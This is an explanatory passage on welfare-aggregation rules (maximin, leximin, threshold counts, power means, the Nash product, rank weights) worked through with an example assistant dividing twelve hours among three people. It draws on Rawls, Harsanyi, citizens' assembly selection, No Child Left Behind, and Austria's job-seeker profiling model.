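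Weights can fail in the same way. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewards meant to make software agents take account of others. One of its formulas multiplies each other agent's expected return by a "caring coefficient" and adds the lowest result to the learner's reward. If returns are positive, a higher coefficient makes an agent look better off, so the learner has less reason to help it. The coefficient works as intended only when returns are negative, for example because every step incurs a penalty.

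### People whom help barely reaches

Maximin gives no weight to gains for anyone above the minimum. Suppose nothing the assistant does can help Cy, so his rate is zero. Every division of the hours then leaves the minimum at zero, and maximin ranks them all equal, whether Ana gets all 12 hours, she and Ben get six each, or the assistant does nothing. Maximin therefore gives the assistant no reason to help Ana or Ben, although helping them would take nothing from Cy.

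Leximin fixes this. Because the lowest numbers tie at zero, the assistant compares the second lowest and then the third. The best split gives Ana 4.8 hours and Ben 7.2, which makes their numbers equal and produces (14.4, 14.4, 0).

But leximin solves this problem only if time doesn't help Cy at all. If an hour helps him even slightly, the lowest number depends on how much time he gets, and leximin makes the same choice as maximin. The table shows what leximin does as his rate falls.

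| Cy's gain per hour | Ana | Ben | Cy | Welfare reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 11 min | 3 h 16 min | 6 h 33 min | 6.5 each |
| 0.1 | 22 min | 33 min | 11 h 5 min | 1.1 each |
| 0.01 | 2 min | 4 min | 11 h 54 min | 0.12 each |
| 0 | 4 h 48 min | 7 h 12 min | none | 14.4, 14.4 and 0 |

If Cy's rate is 0.01, he absorbs almost the whole budget, and all three people end up barely above zero. If his rate is exactly zero, he gets nothing and the other two reach 14.4. A real system would have to estimate Cy's rate, and an error of 0.01 would be enough to switch between these outcomes. A sensible designer would set a cut-off and treat any rate below it as zero, but would need some basis other than the rule for choosing the cut-off.

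Under maximin, someone who responds well to help can also receive all of it if they start far enough behind. If Cy starts 20 units below Ana and Ben, he gets all 12 hours and is still 8 units below them afterward. This is a corner solution in which the assistant gives Ana and Ben no help.

### Levelling down

In each of these cases, Cy at least gains something. The levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named in the 1990s, concerns losses that benefit nobody. Suppose Ana's welfare is 10 and Ben's is 5. If inequality is bad in itself, lowering Ana to 5 removes something bad, so it is an improvement in at least one respect, even though Ana loses and Ben gains nothing. Many people think it is not an improvement in any respect.

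The objection applies most directly to rules that reward equality for its own sake, such as the instruction to minimise the Gini index, which left the assistant idle for ten hours. Maximin neither favours nor opposes levelling down, since it ranks (5, 5) and (10, 5) equally. If the assistant followed maximin and was also told to save electricity whenever two options tie, it would let Ana fall from 10 to 5. Any rule that satisfies strong Pareto, including leximin and the sum rule, ranks (10, 5) higher.

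Some egalitarians accept that levelling down is better in one respect but deny that this counts against their view. The philosopher Larry Temkin grants that a world where everyone is blind is in one way better than a world where only some people are. He does not conclude that anyone should blind the sighted, because he thinks other things matter besides equality.

Leximin avoids the objection only if welfare numbers leave out envy. If Ben's number goes up when Ana does worse, making her worse off helps him, and leximin may recommend it. Fleurbaey, in *Whither Social Choice?*, suggests checking which preferences about other people deserve respect. He thinks it is fine for people not to want to be last, but not for them to prefer levelling down.

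### Rawls's difference principle

The philosopher John Rawls made the best-known argument for putting the worst-off first. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised from the 1971 edition), he considers which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew their own class, talents or interests, a situation he calls the original position. He argues that they would adopt the difference principle, which is narrower than maximin and permits economic inequalities only if they are "to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged".

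The principle applies to the basic structure of a society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and not to each decision people make within them. Rawls compares the prospects of typical members of large groups, such as unskilled workers and entrepreneurs, rather than finding the worst-off individual. He measures those prospects in primary goods, such as income, wealth and authority, which are useful to people whatever their aims in life, so he doesn't need to know how satisfied anyone is. Equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over the principle, so no economic gain to the poorest can justify violating them.

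Suppose entrepreneurs have better prospects than unskilled workers. Under the difference principle, this inequality is just only if reducing the entrepreneurs' advantage would make the workers worse off, perhaps because higher rewards encourage innovation. Rawls calls an arrangement perfectly just when no change to the prospects of the better-off could improve those of the worst-off. If the workers would benefit from the better-off gaining even more, the arrangement is still just, but not perfectly just.

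Rawls expected the interests of people in the middle to mostly match those of the poorest. If advantages for entrepreneurs help unskilled workers, they probably help semi-skilled workers too, a pattern he called chain connection. Where it holds, moving towards the perfectly just arrangement raises everyone's prospects, and the principle leads to similar choices to maximising average utility. He admitted that it might not hold, and in that case he refused to let the better-off veto gains for the worst-off. He also described a version with leximin's tie-breaking, but thought real societies would hardly ever need it.

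Rawls avoided calling the difference principle "maximin" in the book, partly because economists already used that name for a rule about choosing under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) adopted the name but insisted that the criterion for distribution and the rule for uncertain choices were "two very different things". Computer scientists are less careful about the distinction. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use "Rawlsian" for a rule about the welfare of individual agents, and researchers who train language models to do better for their worst-served group of users also draw on Rawls.

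### Harsanyi's objections

Harsanyi had also used an impartial observer who didn't know who they would be, so he accepted that part of Rawls's method. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) objects to the way Rawls's people choose, which is to judge each option by its worst outcome. He imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one nearby and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so anyone who chooses this way must turn it down, however unlikely a crash is, and for the same reason could never cross a street.

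Rawls does not let people in the original position assign probabilities to the social positions they might end up in. Harsanyi replies that this doesn't avoid probabilities, because someone who considers only the worst case is acting as if it were almost certain. He gives his own observer an equal chance of ending up in each position, which leads to maximizing average utility. Rawls answers that many of his reasons for the difference principle have nothing to do with fear of risk. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men were not really disagreeing about decision theory. On his reading, Rawls wanted a model of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi wanted an impersonal standpoint from which to add up utilities.

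Harsanyi also gives examples in which maximin seems to help the wrong person. In one, two patients have severe pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would live only a few months more even with the drug. He says the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two.

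In this example, the cancer patient comes first only if we judge who is worse off by their condition before treatment, or by something other than survival. If welfare is instead the time each patient has left, and whoever goes without the drug dies of pneumonia, then the minimum is zero whichever patient the doctor treats. Maximin therefore ranks the two choices equally, and leximin ranks treating the patient who would live for decades higher.

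Another of his examples is a stronger objection. A society can spend some leftover money either on advanced lessons for a gifted and passionate mathematician or on training for someone with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie their shoelaces. The second person is worse off whatever happens, so maximin and leximin both choose the training, however little it achieves. Harsanyi can make the gain as small as he likes, so the objection doesn't depend on whether learning to tie one's shoes is trivial. He imagines a case like Cy's with a rate of 0.01, in which an expensive treatment would improve one person's condition very slightly but use money that could have put any number of others through higher education.

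Rawls defended such results with Kant's maxim that people are ends and not just means. Harsanyi finds this argument forced. He says that using someone's body or labour for others treats that person as a means, but giving a scarce resource to somebody who needs it more does not. If refusing the worst-off a small benefit did count as using them, then refusing someone else a large benefit for the sake of the worst-off would be worse.

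Harsanyi finds a further difficulty with the difference principle. If technology makes each generation richer than the last, the principle rules out saving for the future, because saving takes from the poorer generation to give to the richer. Rawls had noticed this and assumed that people in the original position care about their descendants, which Harsanyi dismisses as an ad hoc repair. Harsanyi concedes that the usual utilitarian calculation has the opposite fault and can require a society to save more than half its income. He thinks more realistic estimates of what richer descendants would gain would solve that problem.

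Rawls replied to the medical and educational examples that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", never meant for a doctor choosing between patients. In a postscript, Harsanyi calls this "a singularly inept defense". His examples work equally well with hundreds of thousands of patients or students, and he challenges Rawls to say how many people it takes before a different morality applies.

On numbers alone, Harsanyi is right, but Rawls has a better defence in the other limits on his principle. If we measure disadvantage by income, wealth and authority, having cancer does not by itself place anyone among the least advantaged, so the difference principle doesn't require a health service to treat the sickest first. The drawback is that the principle gives illness no weight of its own. A triage system or an assistant that applies maximin directly to individual welfare has none of these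 limits, so the shoelaces example applies to it in full. Even Harsanyi thought that maximin gave reasonable answers in most everyday cases, and he recommended it as an approximation in studies of taxation, where it requires few comparisons between people.

### Where leximin comes from

Leximin also has a mathematical defence that does not depend on the original position. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proved that it is the only way to rank welfare vectors that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and a condition now called Hammond equity. This condition applies when two people's interests conflict and everyone else's welfare stays the same. If one of the two is worse off in both outcomes, the outcome that person prefers is better.

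Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy can have welfare levels of either (100, 20, 4) or (10, 20, 5). Cy is below Ana in both outcomes and does better in the second, and the choice doesn't affect Ben. Hammond equity therefore favours the second outcome, although Ana loses 90 units and Cy gains only one. The Pigou-Dalton condition would support a transfer only if Cy gained as much as Ana lost, whereas Hammond equity sets no limit on how much she loses for each unit he gains.

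Although the condition mentions only two people in conflict, applying it repeatedly lets one person overrule any number of others. If Cy is at 1 and three people are at 100, Hammond equity counts it as an improvement to lower the first of the three to 3 and raise Cy to 1.1. It is another improvement to lower the second to 3 while Cy rises to 1.2, and another to lower the third to 3 while he rises to 1.3. The last outcome therefore counts as better than the first, although three people have lost 97 units each and Cy has gained 0.3. d'Aspremont and Gevers, who prove a version of Hammond's theorem, describe leximin as a dictatorship that belongs to a rank instead of a named person, because the lowest rank whose welfare differs between two outcomes decides which is better.

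If we replace strong Pareto with weak Pareto and add continuity, the conditions yield maximin. Continuity requires that tiny changes in welfare never make a ranking jump. Leximin violates it, which is why its division of the hours can change so abruptly when Cy's rate reaches zero.

Anyone who finds Hammond equity too extreme can reject it, but d'Aspremont and Gevers also derive it from premises that look milder. Suppose a rule can compare people's levels of welfare but not their gains, and that it satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and separability. Suppose also that its ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's welfare in those two.

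Suppose one person is worse off than another in both of two outcomes, and moving from the first outcome to the second helps the worse-off person and hurts the better-off one. Because the rule cannot compare the sizes of gains and losses, it must treat a gain of 1 and a loss of 90 the same as a gain of 90 and a loss of 1. Stretching the scale turns one case into the other. The rule must therefore settle all such conflicts the same way, either always for the worse-off person or always for the better-off person. Always favoring the better-off person produces leximax, which ranks outcomes by the best-off person, then the second best-off, and so on. If we exclude leximax, only leximin remains. Sen gives a closely related derivation in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*.

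The sum rule follows from nearly the same premises if people's gains can be compared but their levels cannot. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that using levels instead of gains makes a planner's task much easier once comparisons between people are allowed at all, which weakens the argument for choosing leximin because levels seem easier to find out. A planner who can compare both levels and gains need not accept either leximin or the sum rule on these grounds. Fleurbaey lists three other sets of conditions that force absolute priority for the worst-off, and points out that giving up separability makes it possible to avoid this result in two of them.

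### Choosing citizens' assemblies

Leximin is already used to choose citizens' assemblies, which are panels of randomly selected residents who deliberate on a policy question. Organisers typically invite thousands of people and draw the panel from those who volunteer. The panel has to meet quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education so that it resembles the population. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more readily than others, so the quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of being chosen.

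The algorithm in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) applies leximin to volunteers' probabilities of selection, as far as the quotas allow. It finds the best lottery over whole panels by that standard and then draws one panel. The algorithm that the Sortition Foundation in the United Kingdom used previously picked members one at a time and was designed only to meet the quotas.

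They compared the two algorithms on data from ten real panels, run by six organisations in Europe and North America. The table shows one panel from each organisation, including the largest of the Sortition Foundation's five.

| Organisation | Volunteers | Places | Chance if all were equal | Lowest chance, older algorithm | Lowest chance, leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
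| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| of by for | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |

On nine of the ten panels, the older algorithm almost never chose some of the volunteers, mostly people with several over-represented characteristics. These people may have been more likely than average to volunteer, but not by enough to offset their low chance of being chosen. On the median panel, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had less than a hundredth of the average chance. Nobody can be a hundred times as likely as average to volunteer, because 2 to 5 per cent of invited people usually respond.

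Leximin also raised the chances of many volunteers, not just an unlucky few. On the median panel, 46 per cent had a lower chance of selection under the older algorithm than anyone had under leximin. Although leximin maximises the lowest chances first, Flanigan and colleagues found that it also reduced inequality across the whole pool. The Gini index fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on nine panels and hardly changed on the MASS LBP panel, where the quotas were loose.

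Leximin's worst problem does not arise when selecting a panel. Each panel has a fixed number of places, so the volunteers' probabilities of being selected always add up to that number. The sum rule therefore ranks all lotteries that meet the quotas equally, and using leximin does not reduce the total. A volunteer who is hard to fit into a panel can affect how the chances are divided but cannot use them up the way Cy used up the assistant's hours. Some volunteers still lose, because raising one person's chance lowers the chances of others.

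By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation alone had selected more than 40 panels with the algorithm. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted the algorithm's output into a list of 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number from lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the panels included them, so someone on 47 of the 1,000 could tell their chance of being selected was 4.7 per cent.

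## Counting people above a threshold

Suppose the assistant's target is for each person to reach a welfare of 12. Ana needs four hours of help to get there, Ben needs six and Cy needs all twelve available hours. If the assistant maximizes the number of people who reach the target, it helps Ana and Ben, which takes ten hours. The remaining two hours would raise Cy's welfare only to 2, so the number is the same whether the assistant spends them on Cy, spends them on Ana or does nothing.

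Another kind of threshold rule minimizes the total amount by which people fall short of the line. An hour cuts this total by 3 if Ana gets it, by 2 if Ben does and by 1 if Cy does, but an hour given to someone already at 12 cuts nothing. The assistant takes Ana to 12, then Ben, and gives Cy the last two hours, for (12, 12, 2). This is the sum rule with a cap on what each person can contribute to the sum. The cap stops Ana from getting all the hours, but Cy still comes last and would get nothing if there were only ten hours.

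Squaring each shortfall before adding makes large gaps count for more, which moves Cy up the queue.

| What the assistant minimises | Time for Ana, Ben and Cy | Welfare | People at 12 | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people below 12 | 4 h, 6 h, none (2 h unused) | (12, 12, 0) | 2 | 12 | 144 |
| Total shortfall | 4 h, 6 h, 2 h | (12, 12, 2) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
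| Squared shortfalls | 3 h 11 min, 4 h 10 min, 4 h 39 min | (9.6, 8.3, 4.7) | 0 | 13.5 | 73.5 |

With squared shortfalls, Cy ends up more than twice as well off as he does with plain shortfalls, but nobody reaches 12. How bad that is depends on whether reaching 12 makes a real difference. If 12 is the pass mark for a licence all three need, the assistant has left all of them without one. If somebody picked 12 as a round number on a smooth scale, missing it by a little hardly matters.

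Counting successes can also favour people close to the line over people who would gain more from the same help, whom adding shortfalls would favour. Suppose Cy starts at 10, Ana starts at 0 and the assistant has two hours. If it maximises the number of successes, it gives both hours to Cy, who crosses the line. If it minimises the total shortfall, it gives both to Ana, because she gains 6 units and Cy would gain only 2.

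Under a count, who gets help depends heavily on where the target is set. With a target of 6.5, all three people can reach it within 12 hours, so the assistant has a reason to help Cy. With a target of 7, they would need almost 13 hours. The assistant then gets Ana and Ben to the target in 5 hours 50 minutes and has no reason to spend the remaining 6 hours 10 minutes on Cy.

### Taking from the poorest to reduce poverty

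The most familiar headcount is the poverty rate, the share of people whose income is below a poverty line. Sen (1976), in *Poverty*, proposed a replacement for it. Suppose the line is 12 and two people have incomes of 2 and 11. If a government takes one unit from the poorer person and gives it to the other, their incomes become 1 and 12, and the poverty rate halves even though the poorer person has lost money.

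Sen proposed two conditions that the headcount fails. Poverty should rise when someone below the line loses income, and when income moves from someone below the line to anyone richer. Total shortfall meets the first condition but not the second. In the example, it stays at 11 after the transfer because it doesn't depend on which poor person has the money. The sum of squared shortfalls, by contrast, rises from 101 to 121.

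Sen's index weights each shortfall by rank. If there are q poor people, the poorest person's shortfall counts q times, the next poorest person's q − 1 times, and so on down to once. He called the approach ordinal because it requires the order of people's incomes but no measure of how much each of them suffers. The index then divides by a number that depends on q, so some of the original problem remains. If the transfer is two units instead of one, the incomes go from 2 and 11 to 0 and 13, and Sen's index falls from 0.58 to 0.50 although the poorest person now has nothing. The sum of the squared shortfalls rises from 101 to 144.

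The squared measure belongs to a family that the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke published in 1984. Each measure in the family is the sum of people's shortfalls, each expressed as a fraction of the line and raised to a chosen power. A power of 0 gives the headcount, 1 gives the total shortfall and 2 gives the squared version. As the power grows, the largest shortfall dominates the sum, and the rule approaches maximin for people below the line.

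### Schools with a pass mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in the United States in January 2002, judged schools largely by the share of pupils who reached a proficiency standard. A school gained nothing under that measure by raising the score of a pupil who would pass anyway, or of one who would still fail.

In 2010 the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach published a study of how this affected pupils in Chicago. They compared fifth graders who took the Illinois state test in 2002, just after the law passed, with fifth graders who took it a year earlier, when little depended on the result. Both groups had also taken the state test in third grade, so Neal and Schanzenbach could compare pupils with similar starting scores and see which did better under the new law.

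Pupils in the middle of the earlier distribution scored higher in reading and mathematics, but those at the bottom did not. The evidence for the strongest pupils was mixed. The pupils furthest behind therefore missed a gain that others received, which fits abandonment better than sacrifice.

Perhaps pupils in the middle respond best to extra teaching, wherever the pass mark is. Chicago's 1996 reform provides a partial check, because sixth graders then also had to clear a lower mark to move up a grade, and gains among them reached further down the scale. Test scores don't record how teachers spent their time, however. The sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings, in research published in 2005, observed teachers at a Texas primary school sorting pupils into safe cases, cases suitable for treatment and hopeless cases, and concentrating on those near the pass mark. That is only one school, but the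 behaviour matches the pattern in Chicago's scores.

### The Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, openly planned to concentrate on the middle group of job seekers. In October 2018 it announced a statistical model that would sort people into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. People went into the high group if they had at least a 66 per cent chance of three months' unsubsidised work within the next seven months. They went into the low group if they had less than a 25 per cent chance of six months' work within two years. Everyone else went into the middle group, including people under 25 whose scores would have put them in the low group.

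The service reasoned that people in the high group would mostly find jobs without help, and that expensive programmes did little for people in the low group. It therefore planned to give the middle group the most intensive counselling and full access to training and job subsidies. The low group would go to an outside provider for cheaper counselling that put personal stability ahead of finding a job quickly. This would have left many of them worse off than under the existing support. Other countries have instead mostly used such models to find people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

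The plan's reasoning is similar to that of a headcount rule, though the plan was not strictly one. But a low predicted chance of getting a job doesn't show that help is wasted, because raising one person's chance from 10 to 20 per cent adds as much to the expected number of people in work as raising another's from 50 to 60. The service also needed to know how much each programme changed people's chances.

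Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025) estimated this in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*. They rebuilt the model with slightly different cut-offs, 55 and 30 per cent, and applied it to people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before profiling could have influenced who got help. They matched people who joined each programme with similar people who had not, and compared how many in each group had unsubsidised jobs three years later.

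| Programme | Gain in employment, middle group | Gain in employment, low group |
|---|---|---|
| Training by outside providers | 4.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 5.7 points | 6.5 points |
| Temporary public and non-profit jobs | 4.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Wage subsidies, upper estimate | 18.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Wage subsidies, lower estimate | 1.0 points | 0.0 points |

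The upper estimate for wage subsidies assumes that employers would have created none of the jobs without the subsidy, and the lower one assumes that they would have created all of them. Eppel and colleagues argue that the true effect lies between the two and is still larger for the low group, since employers are more likely to hire people from the middle group without a subsidy. Only outside training clearly did more for the middle group. Matching cannot rule out differences that the records miss, but these results give the service little support for moving money away from the low group, even if its only aim was to increase the number of people in work.

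Critics had objected on other grounds well before these estimates appeared. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes a published example of the model that deducted 0.14 from a person's score for being a woman, and deducted more for care duties only if the person was a woman. The service replied that the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. The prediction may be accurate, but the service still has to decide how to use it. A deduction could bring a woman more support by moving her from the high group to the middle group, or less by moving her from the middle group to the low group. In the second case, she would lose help partly because employers treat women worse.

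The country's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch, saying it lacked a sufficient legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the service that December, but a higher court overturned that ruling in 2023 and ordered a new review. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. It found that advisers made the real decisions, because they interviewed each job seeker and could overrule the score. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group would have kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures but not to expensive specialised training.

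Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says the decision supports continued use of the tool. But VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that in autumn 2020 the service deleted the data and everything it had developed, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. The dispute was about data protection and automated decisions, so it did not settle whether people with the worst prospects should get less help.

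### Having enough

Some philosophers think we should care about whether people reach a threshold. In 1987 Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that inequality among people who all have enough does not matter morally in itself. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only 40 units are available. If each person got four units, everyone would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Frankfurt concluded that in such conditions it is reasonable to maximise the number of people who have enough.

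The headcount does better here than rules that minimize shortfall. Total shortfall is 10 units whether all ten people die one unit short or two people die with nothing, so minimizing it gives no reason to prefer either outcome. The sum of squared shortfalls is 10 in the first case and 50 in the second, so minimizing it lets everyone die. Both rules treat four units as most of the way to survival, which is wrong if people die with four units just as they do with none.

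In 2003, Roger Crisp proposed a different view, which places the line where an impartial observer would stop feeling compassion. People below the line get absolute priority over people above it, except when the benefits at stake are trivial. Below the line, a benefit matters more the larger it is, the more people receive it and the worse off they are. Above the line, nobody has priority. Crisp sees no reason, for example, to favour the rich over the super-rich when handing out fine wine. His view resembles squared shortfalls below the line and the sum rule above it.

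In 2007, Paula Casal criticized such views for combining two claims. She accepts the first, that it is important for people to have enough, but disputes the second, that no further principle of equality or priority applies once they do. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy each have 12 units of welfare, which is enough, and 30 more units could go to any of them. If the second claim is right, giving Ana all 30 would not be unfair, even if all three were equally entitled to them.

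Moving the line doesn't solve this. A low line leaves large inequalities above it unchallenged, while a high one puts many people who are doing well below it, so that maximizing the headcount means lifting some of them over the line before helping anyone in serious need. Crisp's weighting avoids that last result, but it still gives someone just below a high line absolute priority over everyone just above it. Casal concludes that ensuring that people have enough should be one principle among several. Liam Shields has since defended a weaker view, on which our reasons for helping people change at the line but don't disappear. This seems to keep most of what makes a threshold attractive.

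### Floors as constraints

A designer can also use the threshold to exclude options instead of scoring them. The designer rejects any outcome that leaves someone below the threshold, then uses another rule to choose among the rest. Group recommenders use a similar method called "average without misery", which drops any option that a member rates too low and then averages the ratings for the others.

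With a floor of 4 and the sum rule, the assistant first spends 1 hour 20 minutes on Ana, two hours on Ben and four on Cy. It gives the remaining 4 hours 40 minutes to Ana, for (18, 4, 4). The total is 26, compared with 36 without the floor, and each further unit of floor lowers the total by 2.5. No gain to Ana, however large, can now push Cy below 4. In Scanlon's example, a floor that ruled out an hour of agony would require freeing Jones, whatever the size of the television audience. But a floor does not protect any welfare above it, so Ben gets exactly 4, half of what equal hours would have given him.

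A floor set at each person's starting level of welfare prevents the assistant from making anyone worse off than they started, but still allows it to leave someone unhelped. Its practical advantage is that the assistant can always satisfy it by doing nothing, as long as nobody's welfare would fall without help.

In this example, no floor above about 6.5, the level maximin reaches, can be met for everyone. If Cy gained only 0.1 units per hour, even a floor of 4 would require 40 hours for him alone. When the floor can't be met, a program that treats it as absolute finds no acceptable option, and who loses depends on the fallback the designer has set up. With a floor of 12, lowering it for everyone until it can be met gives each person about 6.5, while maximizing the number of people who reach 12 or minimizing the total shortfall leaves Cy with at most 2.

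Engineers often avoid the problem of having no acceptable option by replacing the floor with a penalty for falling below it. Suppose the floor is 4 and the assistant maximises total welfare minus 1.5 for each unit of shortfall. Below the floor, an hour is worth 5 if it goes to Ben, counting both his gain and the penalty it avoids, and 2.5 if it goes to Cy. Once Ana is above the floor, an hour for her is worth 3. The assistant therefore brings Ben up to 4 and gives Cy nothing, for (30, 4, 0). To protect Cy, the penalty must be more than 2 per unit, or more than 29 if he gains only 0.1 units per hour, so a penalty large enough to protect most people can still fail to protect those who gain least from help.

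A floor on hours instead of welfare avoids this dependence. If the assistant has at least three hours, it can guarantee everyone one, however little that hour achieves. Giving the other nine to Ana produces (30, 2, 1), a total of 33. The guarantee reduces the total only slightly here, but it leaves Cy far below a welfare floor of 4.

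## Rules between the sum and the minimum

The sum rule gives Ana all 12 hours, and maximin gives Cy more than half of them. A continuous range of rules lies between the two. The best-known family raises each person's welfare to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root:

W(u) = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

This is the power mean. Anthony Atkinson based a measure of inequality on it in 1970, so economists often name the family after him. At p = 1 it is the average, which ranks options as the sum rule does. As p falls, low numbers count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity the rule approaches maximin. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 from either side, its value approaches the n-th root of the product, which ranks options as the Nash product does when everyone's gains are measured from zero.

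A small gain to someone with welfare u counts in proportion to u^(p−1). If Cy has half Ana's welfare, a small gain to him counts 2^(1−p) times as much as the same gain to her. This factor is about 1.4 at p = 0.5, 2 at p = 0 and 4 at p = −1. The number 1 − p therefore measures the rule's inequality aversion.

Suppose returns are constant again, so p now describes the rule instead of how hours turn into welfare. For p between 0 and 1, the assistant maximises (3a)^p + (2b)^p + c^p. At the best division, a little extra time adds the same amount to this sum whoever gets it. The amount added per hour is p·3^p·a^(p−1) for Ana, p·2^p·b^(p−1) for Ben and p·c^(p−1) for Cy. These are equal when a^(1−p), b^(1−p) and c^(1−p) are in the ratio 3^p : 2^p : 1, so each person's hours are proportional to their rate raised to the power p/(1 − p). The same formula for hours holds when p is zero or negative.

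| p | Ana | Ben | Cy | Welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sum rule) | 12 h | none | none | (36, 0, 0) | 36 |
| 0.9 | 11 h 42 min | 18 min | 2 seconds | (35.1, 0.6, 0.0) | 35.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 h | 4 h | 2 h | (18, 8, 2) | 28 |
| 0 (Nash product) | 4 h | 4 h | 4 h | (12, 8, 4) | 24 |
| −1 | 3 h 2 min | 3 h 43 min | 5 h 15 min | (9.1, 7.4, 5.3) | 21.8 |
| −5 | 2 h 27 min | 3 h 26 min | 6 h 7 min | (7.3, 6.9, 6.1) | 20.3 |
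| Limit (maximin) | 2 h 11 min | 3 h 16 min | 6 h 33 min | (6.5, 6.5, 6.5) | 19.6 |

When p is positive, people who gain more from the time get more of it, and when p is negative, they get less. Compared with equal hours, Cy is sacrificed at every p between 0 and 1, and Ana at every negative p.

### The Nash product

The mathematician John Nash derived this rule in 1950 for two people bargaining over a deal. His benchmark was what each would have without one. In the example, the product is 3a × 2b × c, or 6abc, so the rates don't affect which division of hours maximizes it, and everyone gets four.

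The Nash product is therefore the only rule in the family that divides the time the same way even if one person's welfare is measured on the wrong scale. If Ana's rate rises from 3 to 30, she still gets four hours. At p = 0.5, her time would grow from 6 hours to almost 11, and at p = −1, it would shrink from about 3 hours to 1 hour 10 minutes.

The Nash product also limits how much time goes to someone who barely benefits. If Cy gains only 0.01 units per hour, the assistant spends almost the whole day on him under maximin and 10 hours 38 minutes under the rule with p = −1. Under the Nash product it spends four hours, which still raises his welfare by only 0.04. But if his rate is exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the assistant does, so the Nash product, like maximin, ranks every use of the day equally, even those that give Ana and Ben nothing.

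The choice of zero point still affects the result. Suppose Ana starts with 18 units and the others with none. If the assistant multiplies gains over these starting points, each person gets four hours. If it multiplies total welfare, the product becomes (18 + 3a) × 2b × c, which is highest when Ben and Cy get six hours each and Ana gets none. Maximizing the Nash product keeps everyone's number above zero where possible, but a person who is already above zero may get no help.

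### Weights that depend on rank

Another way to favour the worse-off is to weight people's welfare by rank instead of level. A generalised Gini rule ranks people from worst-off to best-off, multiplies each person's welfare by the weight for their rank, and adds up the results. A better-off person never gets a larger weight than a worse-off one. The standard Gini weights, as Fleurbaey and colleagues set them out, are 1 for the best-off person, 3 for the next, 5 for the one after that, and so on. Equal weights give the sum rule, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin.

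With constant returns, changing the weights can change the division abruptly rather than gradually. As long as people's ranking stays the same, shifting time from one person to another changes the weighted sum at a constant rate, so the assistant keeps shifting until two people tie or someone reaches zero. Only three divisions can score highest: Ana alone at 36, Ana and Ben at 14.4 each, or all three at about 6.5. With the standard weights these score 36, 57.6 and 58.9, so the assistant makes everyone equal. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the lowest number still counts three times as much as the highest, but the divisions score 36, 43.2 and 39.3, so the assistant gives Cy no time.

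### An objective for an AI that manages human power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes that an AI system should look after people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, instead of their satisfaction. The system then doesn't have to know which goals people actually have.

For each goal a person might have, the system estimates the probability that the person would attain it, discounted for delay. It raises each estimate to a power above 1, which favours reliable options over uncertain ones, then adds the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. This gives I, the person's power in bits. Someone who can bring about any one of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits, so one outcome gives zero bits, two give one bit and 1,024 give ten bits.

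The system then combines everyone's power into one number:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + … + 2^(−ξIₙ))

Each person with I bits of power adds a penalty of 2^(−ξI) to the sum inside the brackets. The penalty is 1 at zero bits and approaches 0 as the person's power grows. The parameter ξ (xi) sets the inequality aversion. Since 2^I is the effective number of goals a person can attain, P ranks outcomes the same way as a power mean of those numbers with p = −ξ. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wrote the sum in that form and recommended a ξ of at least 1.

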